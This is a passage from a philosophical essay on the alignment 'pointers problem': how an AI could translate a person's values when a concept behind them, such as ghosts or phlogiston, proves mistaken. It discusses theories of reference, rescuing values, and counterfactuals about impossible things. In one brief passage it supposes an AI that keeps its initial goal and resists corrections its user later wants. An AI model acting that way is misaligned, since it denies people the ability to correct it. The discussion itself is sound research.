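Norlin replies that Rosati shows such an adviser to be puzzling but not impossible. He adds that her arguments apply only to accounts that require complete information. An account based on what the person is capable of knowing might avoid them. Beaulieu's 1997 thesis, *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, offers another defence by counting people's personal ideals among their motives, so that a person can have a say in what kind of person they become. This is close to Demski's view, since Grace's ideas about how to change her mind are ideals of this sort. Demski also requires less than Rosati's opponents do, because Grace only needs to approve of the way she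 reflects, not to appreciate every possible life.

David Sobel's 1994 article "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" sharpens this difficulty. As the writer Gwern reconstructs the argument in *Against utilitarianism*, an adviser who has not lived a life may lack information that only living it provides. If the adviser lives several lives in turn and remembers them all, those memories change its experience of the later ones. If it forgets each life before starting the next, its verdicts may conflict, and something else has to weigh them.

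Gwern answers that the argument works only if the adviser must never make a mistake. Without that requirement, an adviser with some gaps and contradictions might be good enough. But this reply assumes there is a truth the adviser could be mistaken about. A comment on the post quotes the philosopher David Enoch, who points out that we have reason to keep a watch in good order because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, new batteries could not make it more accurate. Similarly, if whatever Grace concludes after reflection is right because she concludes it, it is unclear why careful reflection should be better than hasty reflection. Demski can say that Grace prefers careful reflection. That gives the AI a reason to respect her preference, but it does not guarantee that careful reflection will lead to the same conclusion each time.

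A small example shows how it might fail to. Suppose Grace's attachment to the land has a strength of 60, and she will refuse to sell if it is 50 or more. She has two things left to learn. The first is that landowners once spread stories about watchful ancestors to stop their tenants from leaving. Learning this halves whatever attachment she has at that point. The second is how much the yearly gatherings helped her relatives through a bad time. Learning this adds 30.

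| Order | Attachment at each stage | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Landowners first | 60 → 30 → 60 | Keep the land |
| Relatives first | 60 → 90 → 45 | Sell |

She learns the same facts in both cases. Wentworth's idealised agent would end up with the same beliefs either way, because updating multiplies the odds by the strength of each piece of evidence, and the order of multiplication makes no difference. There is no comparable rule for how a person's attachments should change.

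Each version of Grace might also approve of how she got there. A reader of a 2012 post on ontological crises recalled being depressed for two weeks after concluding that life had no meaning, then recovering and ending up happier than before. This suggests people can come through such a change well. But Grace's cousin is presumably content with his own change too, so approval afterward is weak evidence. Demski's test is whether Grace would trust the process beforehand.

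### Whether there may be no answer, or too many

In the post *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, the computer engineer Wei Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change around the house and whose world model consists of everyday objects. A prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The new model contains no coins for the robot's utility function to refer to, so the program crashes. Dai suspects that human values may be in a similar position. People who dislike moral arbitrariness will want a principled way to carry their values over to a new ontology, and there may not be one.

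LessWrong's wiki entry *ontological crisis* gives losing faith in God as a clear example, but he does not think it is a severe case. A world of people and matter is the believer's world with the number of gods set to zero. Grace's crisis is also mild by this measure, since she can easily picture her village without ghosts, but picturing it does not settle which of her duties remain.

One reader told Dai that the problem probably had too many solutions rather than none, because a robot's past behaviour is compatible with many values in its new world. This fits Grace's case better, since her life so far does not clearly favour any one response.

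Other commenters on the post disagreed about whether moral reasoning has a definite target. One compared it to mathematicians arguing about an unproved conjecture, who are trying to find a fact that nobody has yet established. A sceptic replied that an ideal mathematical reasoner would reach the same conclusions whatever order it met the arguments in, and that there is usually only one such ideal close to what mathematicians do. The sceptic was unsure whether either is true of moral reasoning. The first commenter took moral agreement and moral progress as evidence that moral reasoning has such an ideal, but the sceptic questioned the examples.

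The gaps may appear even without a change of ontology. In *Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans*, Dai observes that our values seem to return "I don't know" for some situations that we can describe well, such as ones with unimaginably large numbers of people. An AI that learns Grace's standards should therefore expect to find questions for which she has no standards.

### A standard without a full procedure

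Demski's view gives a clear standard for judging an AI, but it is much less clear how to build one that meets that standard. Jérémy, who reviewed *Learning Normativity* with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, describes its subject as a conceptual target for alignment.

Part of the difficulty is a regress. Designers who cannot write down human values can have an AI learn them, but they must then specify how it should learn. They could have it learn that too, and so on. Demski thinks each step gains something, because people can give useful feedback at every level, but no level provides a rule that is safe to optimise without reservation. He hopes for a single learner that handles all the levels together.

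Demski's first attempt uses quantilizers, systems that do not rely fully on their own scoring rule. Given 1,000 plans that are probably safe, a quantilizer might pick one at random from the ten that score highest, instead of always taking the top one. In his design, the system would learn its scoring rule, its range of safe plans and the size of the top group by the same process. He offers this as a proof of concept and lists several obstacles. One is that people cannot judge reasoning they cannot inspect. Another is that an AI that starts with a bad interpretation of their feedback may misread everything they say afterwards as a result.

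A reader doubted that feedback about how to learn would carry over from one case to another. Grace's verdict on her cousin may be informative about debts but not about land. Another reader pointed out that people's distrust of their own first reactions can also be mistaken, so Grace's could be too. *New year, new research agenda post* describes a later plan with a similar aim, which it calls highly ambitious: to find a principled way of modelling people that includes their preferences about how they want to be modelled.

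Designers also have to decide whose standards count, and from what point in time. *Learning Normativity* treats norms as the result of negotiation among many people, and Grace's aunts, for example, may have firm views about which beliefs a granddaughter is allowed to give up. Demski considers an AI that always serves the person as they are at that moment. Such an AI gains nothing by changing the person's values, but its goal changes whenever those values change. An AI that serves the person as they were when it was switched on has a stable goal, but it might resist corrections the person later wants to make.

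An AI could still act sensibly on part of the standard. Suppose it works out twenty ways of reflecting that Grace would accept beforehand. In all twenty she still values honesty, and in eleven she keeps the land. The AI can keep treating honesty as one of her values, since no way of reflecting that she would accept leads her to give it up. One commenter on Gwern's post suggested that when a person's well-informed selves disagree about which of two lives is better, we should regard neither as better. If the AI treats the sale this way, it has no reason to hurry. It could rent out the land for a year, which would bring in some money without giving up the place, and ask Grace again before the lease ends.

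## When a mistaken concept still picks out something real

If an AI asks Grace how people should change their minds after losing a belief in ghosts, it has already concluded that ghosts don't exist. Few people would object in this case, but the AI can't reach that conclusion just because her concept of ghosts contains mistakes, since nearly every concept contains some. People once thought that the Sun moved around the Earth. When astronomers corrected them, they kept believing in the Sun and changed their account of it. A general solution to the pointers problem has to distinguish a concept that refers to something unexpected from one that refers to nothing.

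The views disagree partly because they give different answers about which mistaken concepts still pick out something real, or give no answer. Wentworth's translation method needs an answer to return errors in the right cases. An AI that uses extrapolated beliefs needs one to know when it has only a person's beliefs to rely on.

### The detective's suspects

David Lewis's *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) proposes that a term introduced by a theory names whatever does what the theory says. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), he illustrates this with a detective who explains how X, Y and Z murdered Mr Body, without saying who they are. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and Z took a lead pipe from X in the billiard room. The story gives the names their meaning, so if it is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard and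 of no other three people, then they are X, Y and Z without anyone having to decide it.

To state the idea generally, write the whole theory as one long sentence T[t] containing the new term t. Replacing t with a variable gives T[x], a description that things in the world may or may not fit. The definition is then

t = the only x for which T[x] is true

If nothing fits, the term names nothing, as with "the moon of Venus". Lewis says the term also names nothing if two things fit. "The moon of Mars" is an example, because Mars has two moons.

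This is too strict as it stands. Suppose the detective says Y went to the attic at 11:17, but Y really went at 11:37. His story is false of everyone, yet he has clearly identified the murderers. Lewis therefore lets a term name whatever comes nearest to fitting the description, provided it comes near enough and nothing else comes equally near. He admits nearness is hard to analyse, but thinks it is easy to understand.

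The other words in the theory keep their existing meanings, which rules out matching Carla's ghost to a damp door. In her theory, ghosts are dead people who remember their families, and a door was never a person and has no memories. Formal matching of variables allowed the match because it compared only structure.

The account also works outside science. *Implicit Definitions, Part 2*, a philosophy blog post, points out that a theory of ectoplasm defines "ectoplasm" just as phlogiston theory defines "phlogiston", but that no stipulation can make such a theory true.

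#### Tables, phlogiston and ghosts

Suppose someone believes that a table is solid all the way through, then learns that it is made of atoms with a lot of space in and between them. Part of their theory was wrong, but the atoms still hold up a plate, resist a hand and bruise a shin, so they do nearly everything the person thought a solid table does. By Lewis's standard, the person was right that there is a table, even though they were mistaken about its structure.

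It is harder to argue that the word "phlogiston" picked out something real. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning objects released a substance called phlogiston. *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* recounts the usual argument against them, which is that the weights of the materials show that burning absorbs oxygen and releases no such substance. Lewis thought that the word named nothing because phlogiston theory came "nowhere near being realized".

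*Structural realism versus standard scientific realism* (2011), however, argues that phlogiston theory correctly described part of the world's causal structure and that some of its central terms can be regarded as referring. For instance, phlogiston chemists recognised that burning and rusting are the same kind of process and that smelting reverses it. Whether that is enough to say the theory picked out something real depends on how much one expects of a theory.

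The concept of a ghost seems to be a clearer case of failing to pick out anything real. In the usual theory, a ghost is a dead person who survives, has moods, remembers the living and sometimes makes noises. Damp timber makes noises, but it doesn't fit the rest of that description.

#### Which beliefs define the term

"Near enough" is vague, and so is the list. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, observes that nothing seems to determine which of a theory's assumptions help to define its terms. If "ghosts enjoy incense" is part of what Carla means by "ghost", a spirit that hates incense is a poor candidate for being one, but if it is just something she believes about ghosts, the spirit qualifies and she was wrong about the incense. This doesn't matter for damp timber, which wouldn't count as a ghost on any reasonable list.

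It is also unclear which version of a theory fixes the meaning of its terms after people revise it. If the original version does, historians of physics know more than physicists about what "electron" means, as *How to Define Theoretical Terms* notes. If the current version does, the meaning changes with every correction. Lewis found both answers defensible despite their drawbacks and hoped for an answer in between.

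An AI that extrapolates Carla's beliefs faces the same choice, because the kind of ghost that seems most likely after a year of filming is a shy one, which fits her current theory but not her original one.

### One term that refers only some of the time

In the 1770s, the chemist Joseph Priestley heated a compound of mercury in a closed chamber and collected the gas it gave off. According to *Chemical Revolution*, a set of university lecture slides, candles flared in the gas, charcoal glowed brighter and recently suffocated mice revived. The gas was oxygen, but Priestley called it "dephlogisticated air" because he thought it could take up more phlogiston than ordinary air.

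Priestley seems to have been talking about something real when he described what this gas did to mice. Yet "air without phlogiston" doesn't seem to be simply another description of oxygen, since phlogiston doesn't exist. The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed in 1978 that what the term refers to varies from one use to another. On his view, Priestley was referring to oxygen when he meant the gas in his chamber, but to nothing when he meant air from which something had removed the phlogiston.

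It is hard to tell which uses of a mistaken term refer to something real and which depend on the mistaken theory. Consider the sentence "Dephlogisticated air keeps mice alive because it has room for their phlogiston." The first half seems to be about oxygen, while the second half relies on the mistaken theory, yet "dephlogisticated air" is the subject of both. Priestley could hardly have separated the two uses, because he thought the gas in his chamber and the air without phlogiston were the same thing.

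If Kitcher is even roughly right, an AI translating a person's values should work out what a word refers to each time the person uses it, rather than giving the word one fixed meaning or marking it as an error. When Grace says "the ancestors would be ashamed" about an unpaid debt, she may be referring to standards that her grandparents really held and taught her, even though she refers to nothing when she says "the ancestors are watching".

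*The Pointer Resolution Problem*, a post about a similar difficulty, imagines an eighteenth-century altruist who is wondering whether to eat meat and asks whether animals have souls. Explaining why "soul" is the wrong concept might make the altruist walk away. The post suggests instead answering what the altruist meant to ask, which is roughly whether animals matter morally. This translation works for that use of "soul", but it would not help if the altruist went on to ask where an animal's soul goes when it dies.

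The post also warns that a vague concept may guide an AI well at first and then become ambiguous as the AI learns more. "Soul" might turn out to mean the ability to feel pain, to make plans, or to care about others. Each meaning applies to a different set of animals, and the altruist's question gives no reason to prefer any one of them.

### Whether the answer depends on a theory of reference

Lewis's account is one version of the description theory of reference. The philosopher Mark Pinder compares it with the causal-historical theory, on which a term refers to whatever someone originally named with it, as long as later users acquired the term from earlier ones in the right way. On the causal theory, people can be wrong about almost everything they say about a thing and still be talking about it.

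The two theories can conflict over whether a ghost exists. Suppose the first person in Carla's family to use the word "ghost" heard a creak, pointed up the stairs and said, "Whatever is making that noise is our ghost." The noise came from damp oak timber. The description theory implies that the family's ghost does not exist, while a simple version of the causal theory implies that it does exist and is the timber.

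Stich's *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996) examines an argument with the same structure but much larger stakes. Some philosophers, including Paul Churchland, hold that the everyday theory of the mind is so badly mistaken that there are no beliefs or desires. To reach that conclusion, they need a further premise about when a mistaken theory's terms refer, which the description theory can provide. But if the causal theory is right, people could be wrong about nearly everything to do with beliefs and still have them.

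Stich had once accepted such an argument himself. Which theory of reference is correct depends on what such a theory is for. It could try to capture people's intuitions about what words refer to, or it could describe a relation between words and the world that is useful to science, and these aims might favour different theories. Stich eventually rejected the inference from what words refer to to what exists, which had brought reference into the debate in the first place. Someone who knows that "ghost" refers to nothing still has to infer that there are no ghosts, and it is hard to justify that inference without already knowing whether there are any.

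In *Eliminativism and the Theory of Reference*, Jackson (2009) discusses Stich's way out and treats a theory of reference as a theory of what words are about. It is hard to do without such a theory entirely, because an AI has to know what Carla is talking about before it can look for it, and it can't learn that by studying her house.

Still, Stich's argument is a useful warning. If the AI told Carla that her ghost exists after all and is a piece of oak, it would be choosing a theory of reference, not reporting anything new about the timber, the hinges or her late grandmother. Carla wants to know whether someone she loved is still there and can be happy, and the answer to that is the same under both theories.

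### Rescuing what people valued

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky imagines people who care about warmth for its own sake, much as Ana cares about her friend's happiness. They then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Yudkowsky thinks they should conclude that they have learned what warmth is made of and go on valuing it, rather than despair that the universe contains no real warmth. His default rule is that when X turns out to consist of Y, people should feel about Y as they felt about X.

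Yudkowsky presents this as advice about what to value, which physics cannot settle. Someone could consistently stop caring about warmth or care about moving particles. He asks people who are still confused which kind of person they would rather become.

The rule suits solid tables, but it doesn't directly apply to ghosts, because ghosts have not turned out to consist of anything. One could instead look for the nearest real thing. Yudkowsky shows how this can go wrong, using the example of caloric, a fluid that scientists once believed to be heat. Suppose people had decided that caloric made warmth good. If they learned that caloric doesn't exist and looked for the real thing most like it, they might settle on electricity and start valuing that. They would do better to go back to the feelings they had about warmth before they heard of caloric, and attach those to the motion of particles.

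He calls this "rewind and rescue". For Carla, it might mean going back from "keep the ghosts happy" to the affection for her grandmother that made the idea appealing. She can still act on that affection by tending the grave or cooking her grandmother's recipes. The method offers less to the widow who wanted her husband to be somewhere. Her love for him came before any theory of ghosts, but she now wants him to still exist, and no earlier value she could go back to would give her that.

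Rewinding can also go too far. Yudkowsky notes that Christian theology seems to have helped people to reject slavery, partly through the belief that God created all souls equal. Someone who discarded every moral conclusion that depended on a factual mistake might also discard the rejection of slavery. Grace could lose her honesty in the same way, since she learned it from stories about ghosts. Yudkowsky leaves open how much of a person's explicit moral thinking an AI should keep, listing possibilities that range from preserving it wherever that takes no enormous stretch to starting again from the person's untaught feelings.

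He also suggests asking what one would have grown up valuing if one had always known the truth. People who had always known what heat is would probably still like warm summers. The test is less useful for Grace. If she had grown up without believing in ghosts, she might have seen her family's land as an ordinary field, but that doesn't show that she should see it that way now.

### Near enough for what?

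Arbital introduces the idea of extrapolated volition by asking whether to bring lemonade to someone who wants orange juice when there is none. Lemonade is a good substitute if the person is thirsty, but a poor one if they are making an orange cake. The two drinks are equally similar in both cases, so their similarity alone can't determine whether lemonade is a good substitute.

The same is true of ghosts. Suppose the AI finds that damp timber and a stray cat in the attic are causing the noises in Carla's house. The table lists five of her beliefs about the ghost, each with one weight for its importance in explaining the noises and another for its importance to what she values. The numbers are invented, and each set of weights adds up to 10.

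| Carla's belief about the ghost | Weight for explanation | Weight for value | True of the timber | True of the cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It makes noises at night | 4 | 0 | yes | yes |
| It is quieter in dry weather | 3 | 0 | yes | no |
| It was once a member of the family | 1 | 3 | no | no |
| It knows the family | 1 | 2 | no | yes |
| It can be happy or miserable | 1 | 5 | no | yes |

The timber scores 7 for explanation and 0 for value, and the cat scores 6 for explanation and 7 for value. An AI trying to predict the noises should identify the ghost with the timber, while one trying to preserve what Carla cares about should identify it with the cat.

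But the cat is not near enough either. Carla might be glad to learn about it and put out some food, but she would not think she had found her grandmother. Having once been a member of the family may be a requirement for her. If so, the cat's contentment cannot make up for failing it, but a weighted total would let one feature offset the other. Only Carla can say which features are requirements, so a method for finding the nearest thing still needs information about her standards, as Demski argued.

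Ties between candidates also matter less for value than for naming. On Lewis's account, a term with two equally good candidates names neither. Yudkowsky imagines that people had valued the heat of a fireplace and the "heat" of a chilli pepper as a single thing. When they learn that the two are physically different, they can value both. An AI that returned an error because it found two good matches would be withholding something people wanted without good reason.

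### Sorting the cases

An obvious way to check a proposed method is to try it on concepts that fail in different ways. *A Test Suite for Concepts* provides such concepts and says that a concept "binds to" reality if an agent can use it to make reliable predictions about new examples. This criterion is not much use for finding failures, because phlogiston theory also made successful predictions. *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* reports that the theory at first fitted the evidence about as well as its rival.

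One of the more revealing examples that readers proposed is the inside of a brick, from a story by the physicist Richard Feynman. Nobody has seen the inside of a brick, since breaking it only produces new surfaces, but it would be absurd for an AI to report that there isn't one. Another reader worried that chairs have nothing in common except that one person can sit on them. That may make "chair" a poor concept for a physicist, but that shared feature is what matters to someone who wants to sit down.

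The cases that have come up in discussions of the pointers problem can be sorted as follows.

| Concept | The mistake | What is there | What an AI could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Only details | A pattern that recurs all over the Earth | Use the concept |
| Solid table | It has no gaps | Atoms that hold together | Use the concept and correct the physics |
| Pure whiteness | It contains no colours | A mixture of colours | Provide white things, but not purity |
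| Perpetual motion machine | It is possible | Nothing | Find out what the person wanted it for |
| Ghost | The dead are still present | Noises, memories and inherited standards | Treat different uses of the word differently |
| Conscious experience | Disputed | Disputed | Avoid treating it as unreal |

Unlike ghosts, perpetual motion machines could never be found, if physics is right. Yet the wish for one may be easier to satisfy than the wish for a ghost. Some clocks wind themselves using small changes in temperature and run for years. One of these would delight a person who only wanted a clock that never needs winding, but not an inventor who wanted to prove the physicists wrong.

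The example of pure whiteness comes from a commenter on Wentworth's essay, who took it from the neuroscientist Michael Graziano. People see white as brightness with all colour removed, but white light is a mixture of many colours. Lewis's later *Naming the Colours* treats ordinary beliefs about colour as a theory that defines colour words, and again lets those words refer to whatever fits the theory closely enough. By that standard, white exists and people are wrong about its composition. The mistake doesn't matter to someone who just wants white walls, but it matters to someone who loves white because it seems untouched by any colour, since the feature they cared about isn't there.

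The commenter added that Graziano regards conscious experience as another example. On his theory, the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention, which makes attention seem like a nonphysical inner experience. The commenter remarked that this would be rather awkward for ethics. A reader of *The Pointer Resolution Problem* made a similar point about souls, saying that if people really care about suffering, and suffering is a matter of felt experience, it is not obvious that the concept of suffering is any less confused than the concept of a soul.

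The usual objection to Graziano is that experience is unlike ghosts. A ghost can seem to be on the stairs when nothing is there, but if someone seems to be in terrible pain from their own point of view, that is already terrible. A defender of Graziano can reply that the brain's simplified model would produce exactly this conviction.

Lewis would expect the word "pain" to still refer to something real after the discovery. He thought mental states would turn out to be whatever brain states have the causes and effects that common sense assigns to them, such as being caused by injury and making people wince. A brain state like this would be close enough to the common-sense idea of pain for the purposes of explanation. Whether it is close enough for people's values to apply to it depends on whether they care about pain because of what it does or because of how it feels, and Graziano's theory calls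 the feeling into question.

Wrongly treating experience as unreal would be a much worse mistake for an AI than wrongly treating ghosts as real, which does little harm beyond wasting some incense. The AI would stop counting Ana's friend's happiness, and everyone else's, as something it could get right or wrong. It should therefore require far stronger grounds before returning an error for happiness than for ghosts, even if the arguments against the two look alike.

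## Whether there is a fact about what would make ghosts happy

An AI that has concluded "ghost" refers to nothing may still need to know what would please ghosts if there were any. In the incense calculation, Carla gave a probability of 0.8 that incense would make them happy. If there is a fact about what ghosts would enjoy, she could be wrong, and an AI that knew better could correct her. If there is no such fact, the AI can find out what she believes but cannot check it, and neither she nor a neighbour who thinks ghosts hate incense is mistaken.

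### Which possible animal would be a unicorn

Most people would say that unicorns do not exist but could have. The philosopher Saul Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity* (1980), denied that they could have existed. He called this his favourite example of a view that seems obviously wrong, and admitted that his defence of it never convinced anyone.

Kripke argued that "tiger" names a species, so an animal with a tiger's stripes and a reptile's insides would only be a "fool's tiger", much as pyrite is fool's gold. People can use the word without knowing what is inside a tiger, because there are real tigers for biologists to examine. "Unicorn" is supposed to name a species too, but there are no unicorns to examine, and the stories describe only their appearance. Animals that matched the stories could have been mammals, reptiles or amphibians. These would be different species, and the stories give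 no reason to count one of them rather than another as the unicorn. Kripke concluded that we cannot say under what circumstances there would have been unicorns.

In a 1973 talk, *Vacuous Names and Fictional Entities*, Kripke argued that a horse-like animal with one horn would not necessarily be a unicorn. He imagined that someone finds a new fragment of the myth, describing fool's unicorns that sold for high prices until people discovered what was inside them. The fragment makes sense, which it would not if "unicorn" meant any horse-like animal with one horn. He allowed an exception for a myth that gives a complete biological description, but myths rarely do.

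Kripke treated fictional people the same way. If Charles Darwin had chosen another line of work, he might have done everything Sherlock Holmes does in the stories, but he would not have been Holmes. According to Brock's 2014 review of *Reference and Existence*, the book of Kripke's 1973 Oxford lectures, Kripke argued there that a story rarely contains enough detail to identify any single possible individual, and extended the point to dragons.

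Other philosophers have resisted this conclusion. Pruss (2013), in *The possibility of unicorns*, treats "unicorn" as a vague word that we could make precise by choosing any species that fits the stories. On the theory of vagueness he uses, a sentence is true if it is true on every such choice. "There could have been unicorns" is therefore true, because each of these species could have existed. "If there were unicorns, they would give milk" is true if we choose a mammal and false if we choose a reptile, so it is neither true nor false.

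Michael Dummett also argued that there could have been unicorns, and thought that this possibility refuted a standard logic of necessity. Walters (2014), in *The Possibility of Unicorns and Modal Logic*, shows that Dummett's argument against the logic is invalid as he stated it. *Could there have been unicorns* defends Kripke but presents his claim as one about what the word "unicorn" means. On that reading, Kripke's claim allows that there could have been horses with horns.

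### Whether ghosts are like unicorns

"Ghost" seems to work less like "tiger" than like "widow", which applies to anyone who fits a description. Someone who survived their own death would be a ghost whatever they were made of. An AI can therefore use the description to tell what would count as a ghost, without worrying that something might fit it but be made of the wrong stuff.

Some of Carla's ghosts are also better defined than Holmes, because many possible people could have played his role but only one person could be her grandmother's ghost. Kripke made a similar point about Moses. If the name refers to a real man, we can ask what would have happened if that man had never gone into religion or politics, even if nobody had then done what the Bible describes. Carla can likewise ask what her grandmother would enjoy now, and an AI can look for evidence in old letters. If they show that she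 left the room whenever someone lit a candle, she would probably not want incense.

There is less evidence about Grace's ancestors of ten generations ago, who were real people but left no letters. A household spirit who was never a living person is in the same position as Holmes. Even the grandmother wrote nothing while alive that shows what dying does to a person's tastes. The table lists three possibilities that all fit the description of a dead person who survives.

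| What ghosts are like | Carla lights incense while thinking of them | The AI lights it while she is out |
|---|---|---|
| They keep their senses | They enjoy it | They enjoy it |
| They perceive only what the living think about them | They enjoy being remembered | They notice nothing |
| They remember the living but perceive nothing | They notice nothing | They notice nothing |

All three kinds would be ghosts because they fill the role that defines a ghost. But that role doesn't determine whether an offering made by a machine would please a ghost.

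Carla could add "enjoys incense" to the description, which would make it true by definition that ghosts enjoy incense. But she would probably object, because she thinks she could discover that the incense had been annoying her grandmother for years.

By Pruss's test, "incense would please ghosts" is neither true nor false, because it holds for some candidates and not for others. An AI can still use Carla's figure of 0.8. The commenter pictures a probability distribution over worlds, and in each world that contains ghosts, incense either pleases them or does not. The 0.8 is the share of those worlds in which it does, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. She and the AI do not need to agree on which of these worlds is the right one to consult.

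### If ghosts are impossible

That solution works only if some possible worlds contain ghosts, and there may be no such worlds. A philosopher who thinks that a mind must be a process in a living body will say that ghosts are impossible. Kripke argued against such views, though he described the mind–body problem as "wide open and extremely confusing". Ghosts might also be impossible for the simpler reason that the believer's idea of them contradicts itself, for example if they can pass through any wall but not a locked door.

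The standard account of "if A were the case, C would be the case" comes from Robert Stalnaker's "A Theory of Conditionals" (1968) and David Lewis's *Counterfactuals* (1973). Roughly, the conditional is true if C is true in the worlds where A is true that otherwise differ as little as possible from ours. To decide whether Carla would have missed her bus if she had overslept, one imagines that she overslept and keeps the timetable the same.

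If A is impossible, there are no worlds where A is true. Stalnaker and Lewis both count the conditional "if A were true, C would be true" as true in that case, whatever C is. So if ghosts are impossible, it is true that burning incense would please them if they existed, and also true that it would anger them. The same holds for every other action, so an AI trying to please ghosts could not use these conditionals to choose what to do.

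#### Adding impossible worlds

Daniel Nolan objected to this result in "Impossible Worlds: A Modest Approach" (1997). One of his examples concerns Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle, that is, to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. Mathematicians later proved that this is impossible. It seems true that if Hobbes had secretly succeeded, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared, and false that they would have. On the standard account, both statements are true.

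Nolan's remedy is to add impossible worlds, which are ways that things could not be. Every impossible claim is true in at least one of them. One then evaluates the conditional as before. In the impossible worlds most like ours where Hobbes squares the circle in secret, the children never hear about it. Nolan suggests counting every possible world as closer to ours than any impossible one, so that the new worlds make no difference to ordinary conditionals such as the one about the bus.

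Francesco Berto and Mark Jago defend the approach at length in *Impossible Worlds* (2019). Which similarities between worlds matter depends on the context, which makes the ghost question harder than the one about Hobbes. There are impossible worlds where incense pleases ghosts, others where it angers them and others where it does both. If the speakers take Carla's family stories for granted, the closest worlds are presumably those where the stories are true. If they take for granted what is known about smell, the closest ghosts may have no noses and be indifferent to incense. The question can have an informative answer if we allow impossible worlds, but someone still has to decide which similarities count.

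#### Keeping the standard account

Timothy Williamson defends the standard account in "Counterpossibles" (2018). He thinks that people judge conditionals by a rule of thumb, rejecting "if A, then not C" once they have accepted "if A, then C". The rule is good when A is possible, but when A is impossible it leads people to reject true statements. Williamson compares this with statements about empty groups. People hesitate to accept both "every ghost is happy" and "every ghost is unhappy", although both are true if there are no ghosts.

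He also points to a drawback of the alternative. Hesperus and Phosphorus are both the planet Venus, so swapping the names should not change whether a claim about how things would have been is true. "If Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Hesperus would not have been Phosphorus" looks trivially true. Swapping one name gives "If Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Phosphorus would not have been Phosphorus", which someone who believes in impossible worlds will probably want to reject. They then have to deny that swapping the names always preserves truth in such claims.

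Mathematical proofs also offer some support for the standard account. To prove that there is no largest prime number, a mathematician supposes that there is one and shows that there would then be a larger one. The mathematician also accepts that there would be no larger one, since that is what "largest" means. The proof works because the supposition leads to both conclusions.

On Williamson's view, an AI could still get some guidance, but it would have to ask what Carla believes about ghosts. "If there were ghosts, incense would please them" would be useless to it, while "Carla believes that ghosts enjoy incense" is an ordinary statement about Carla and may well be false.

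### When the probability of ghosts is zero

An AI that reasons with probabilities can run into the same problem without considering any conditionals in English. The usual definition of a conditional probability is a ratio:

P(pleased | ghosts) = P(pleased and ghosts) / P(ghosts)

If Carla's probability that ghosts exist is 0.001 and her probability that ghosts exist and incense pleases them is 0.0008, the ratio of the second to the first is 0.8. If she is certain that there are no ghosts, both probabilities are zero, and 0/0 is undefined.

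An event with zero probability can still be possible. A fair coin tossed forever has zero probability of landing heads every time, but that outcome is logically possible. The question of how many tails there would be in that case still makes sense, although the ratio that defines conditional probability is undefined.

Karl Popper's solution, in an appendix to *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), was to treat conditional probabilities as basic and not define them by a ratio. The functions that follow his rules are now known as Popper functions. One of the rules is

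P(A and B | C) = P(A | B and C) × P(B | C)

Let A be "incense pleases ghosts", let B be "there are ghosts" and let C be something trivially true. For someone who assigns ghosts zero probability, the rule becomes 0 = P(pleased | ghosts) × 0. Setting P(pleased | ghosts) to 0.8 satisfies this, so the person can consistently be certain that there are no ghosts and still have a view about what ghosts would enjoy.

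If there are only finitely many possibilities, a Popper function amounts to a ranked list of ordinary probability distributions. The first contains the person's everyday beliefs. The second applies only if they learn something to which the first gave probability zero, and so on down the list. An AI whose p is exactly zero would otherwise be indifferent even to free offerings, but it could use the next distribution in the list to break ties. It could then choose the family dinner date that ghosts would prefer, without ever spending anything on them.

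Popper's rules do not determine the value, since the equation above holds for both 0.1 and 0.8. Taking the limit of the ratio as the probability of ghosts shrinks towards zero does not determine it either, because the limit depends on why the probability shrinks.

The film of Carla's house counted far more heavily against sociable ghosts, which usually enjoy incense, than against shy ones, which enjoy it with probability 0.08. After enough uneventful years, nearly all of the remaining probability belongs to shy ghosts, and the ratio approaches 0.08. If her doubts came instead from a general argument that no mind can outlive its brain, both kinds would become less likely in the same proportion, and the ratio would remain at 0.8. The probability of ghosts approaches zero either way, but incense would probably bother any ghosts if her doubts came from the film and please them if her doubts came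 from the general argument.

Popper functions also don't help if the idea of a ghost contradicts itself, because they assign every statement a probability of 1 conditional on a contradiction. Incense would then be certain both to please such ghosts and to anger them. The standard account of conditionals has a similar result.

### Filling the gaps in a story

People often agree about things that do not exist. Anyone who has read the Sherlock Holmes stories knows that Holmes lives in Baker Street, although no such person ever lived there. Kripke observes that such agreement is not trivial even when it concerns what exists within a story. For example, the ghost of the prince's father in *Hamlet* is probably meant to be real, while the dagger that Macbeth sees is not.

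Lewis's "Truth in Fiction" (1978) asks what makes statements of this kind true when the text is silent. Conan Doyle never wrote that Holmes had no third nostril, but it is true in the stories. Other statements, such as that Inspector Lestrade's blood type is A, are neither true nor false.

Lewis's first analysis fills gaps in a story with facts about the real world. It counts a statement as true in the story if the statement is true in the worlds most like ours among those where someone tells the story as known fact. Holmes has two nostrils because real people do. In "The Adventure of the Speckled Band", Holmes concludes that a snake climbed down a bell rope to reach its victim and then climbed back up. The zoologist Carl Gans argued that the snake was a Russell's viper, which cannot climb a rope. If the snakes in the story are like real snakes, the analysis has the odd consequence that Holmes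 got the case wrong.

The second analysis uses the shared beliefs of the community where the story originated, meaning those that nearly everyone there holds and thinks everyone else holds. The relevant worlds are those most like the world as that community believed it to be. If Conan Doyle's first readers saw nothing wrong with a snake that climbs ropes, Holmes solved the case. Other stories can also affect what is true in a story. Lewis imagines writing a tale about a dragon called Scrulch without mentioning fire, and thinks Scrulch may breathe fire anyway because dragons in such tales do.

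This is probably the closest philosophical model of the commenter's proposal. It uses what people believe as evidence about beings that do not exist, and it can answer questions nobody has considered. Suppose Carla's family never discussed whether ghosts mind cameras, but everyone in her town assumes the dead value their privacy. Then the ghosts in the family's stories would dislike being filmed, and the AI's year of recordings would have annoyed them.

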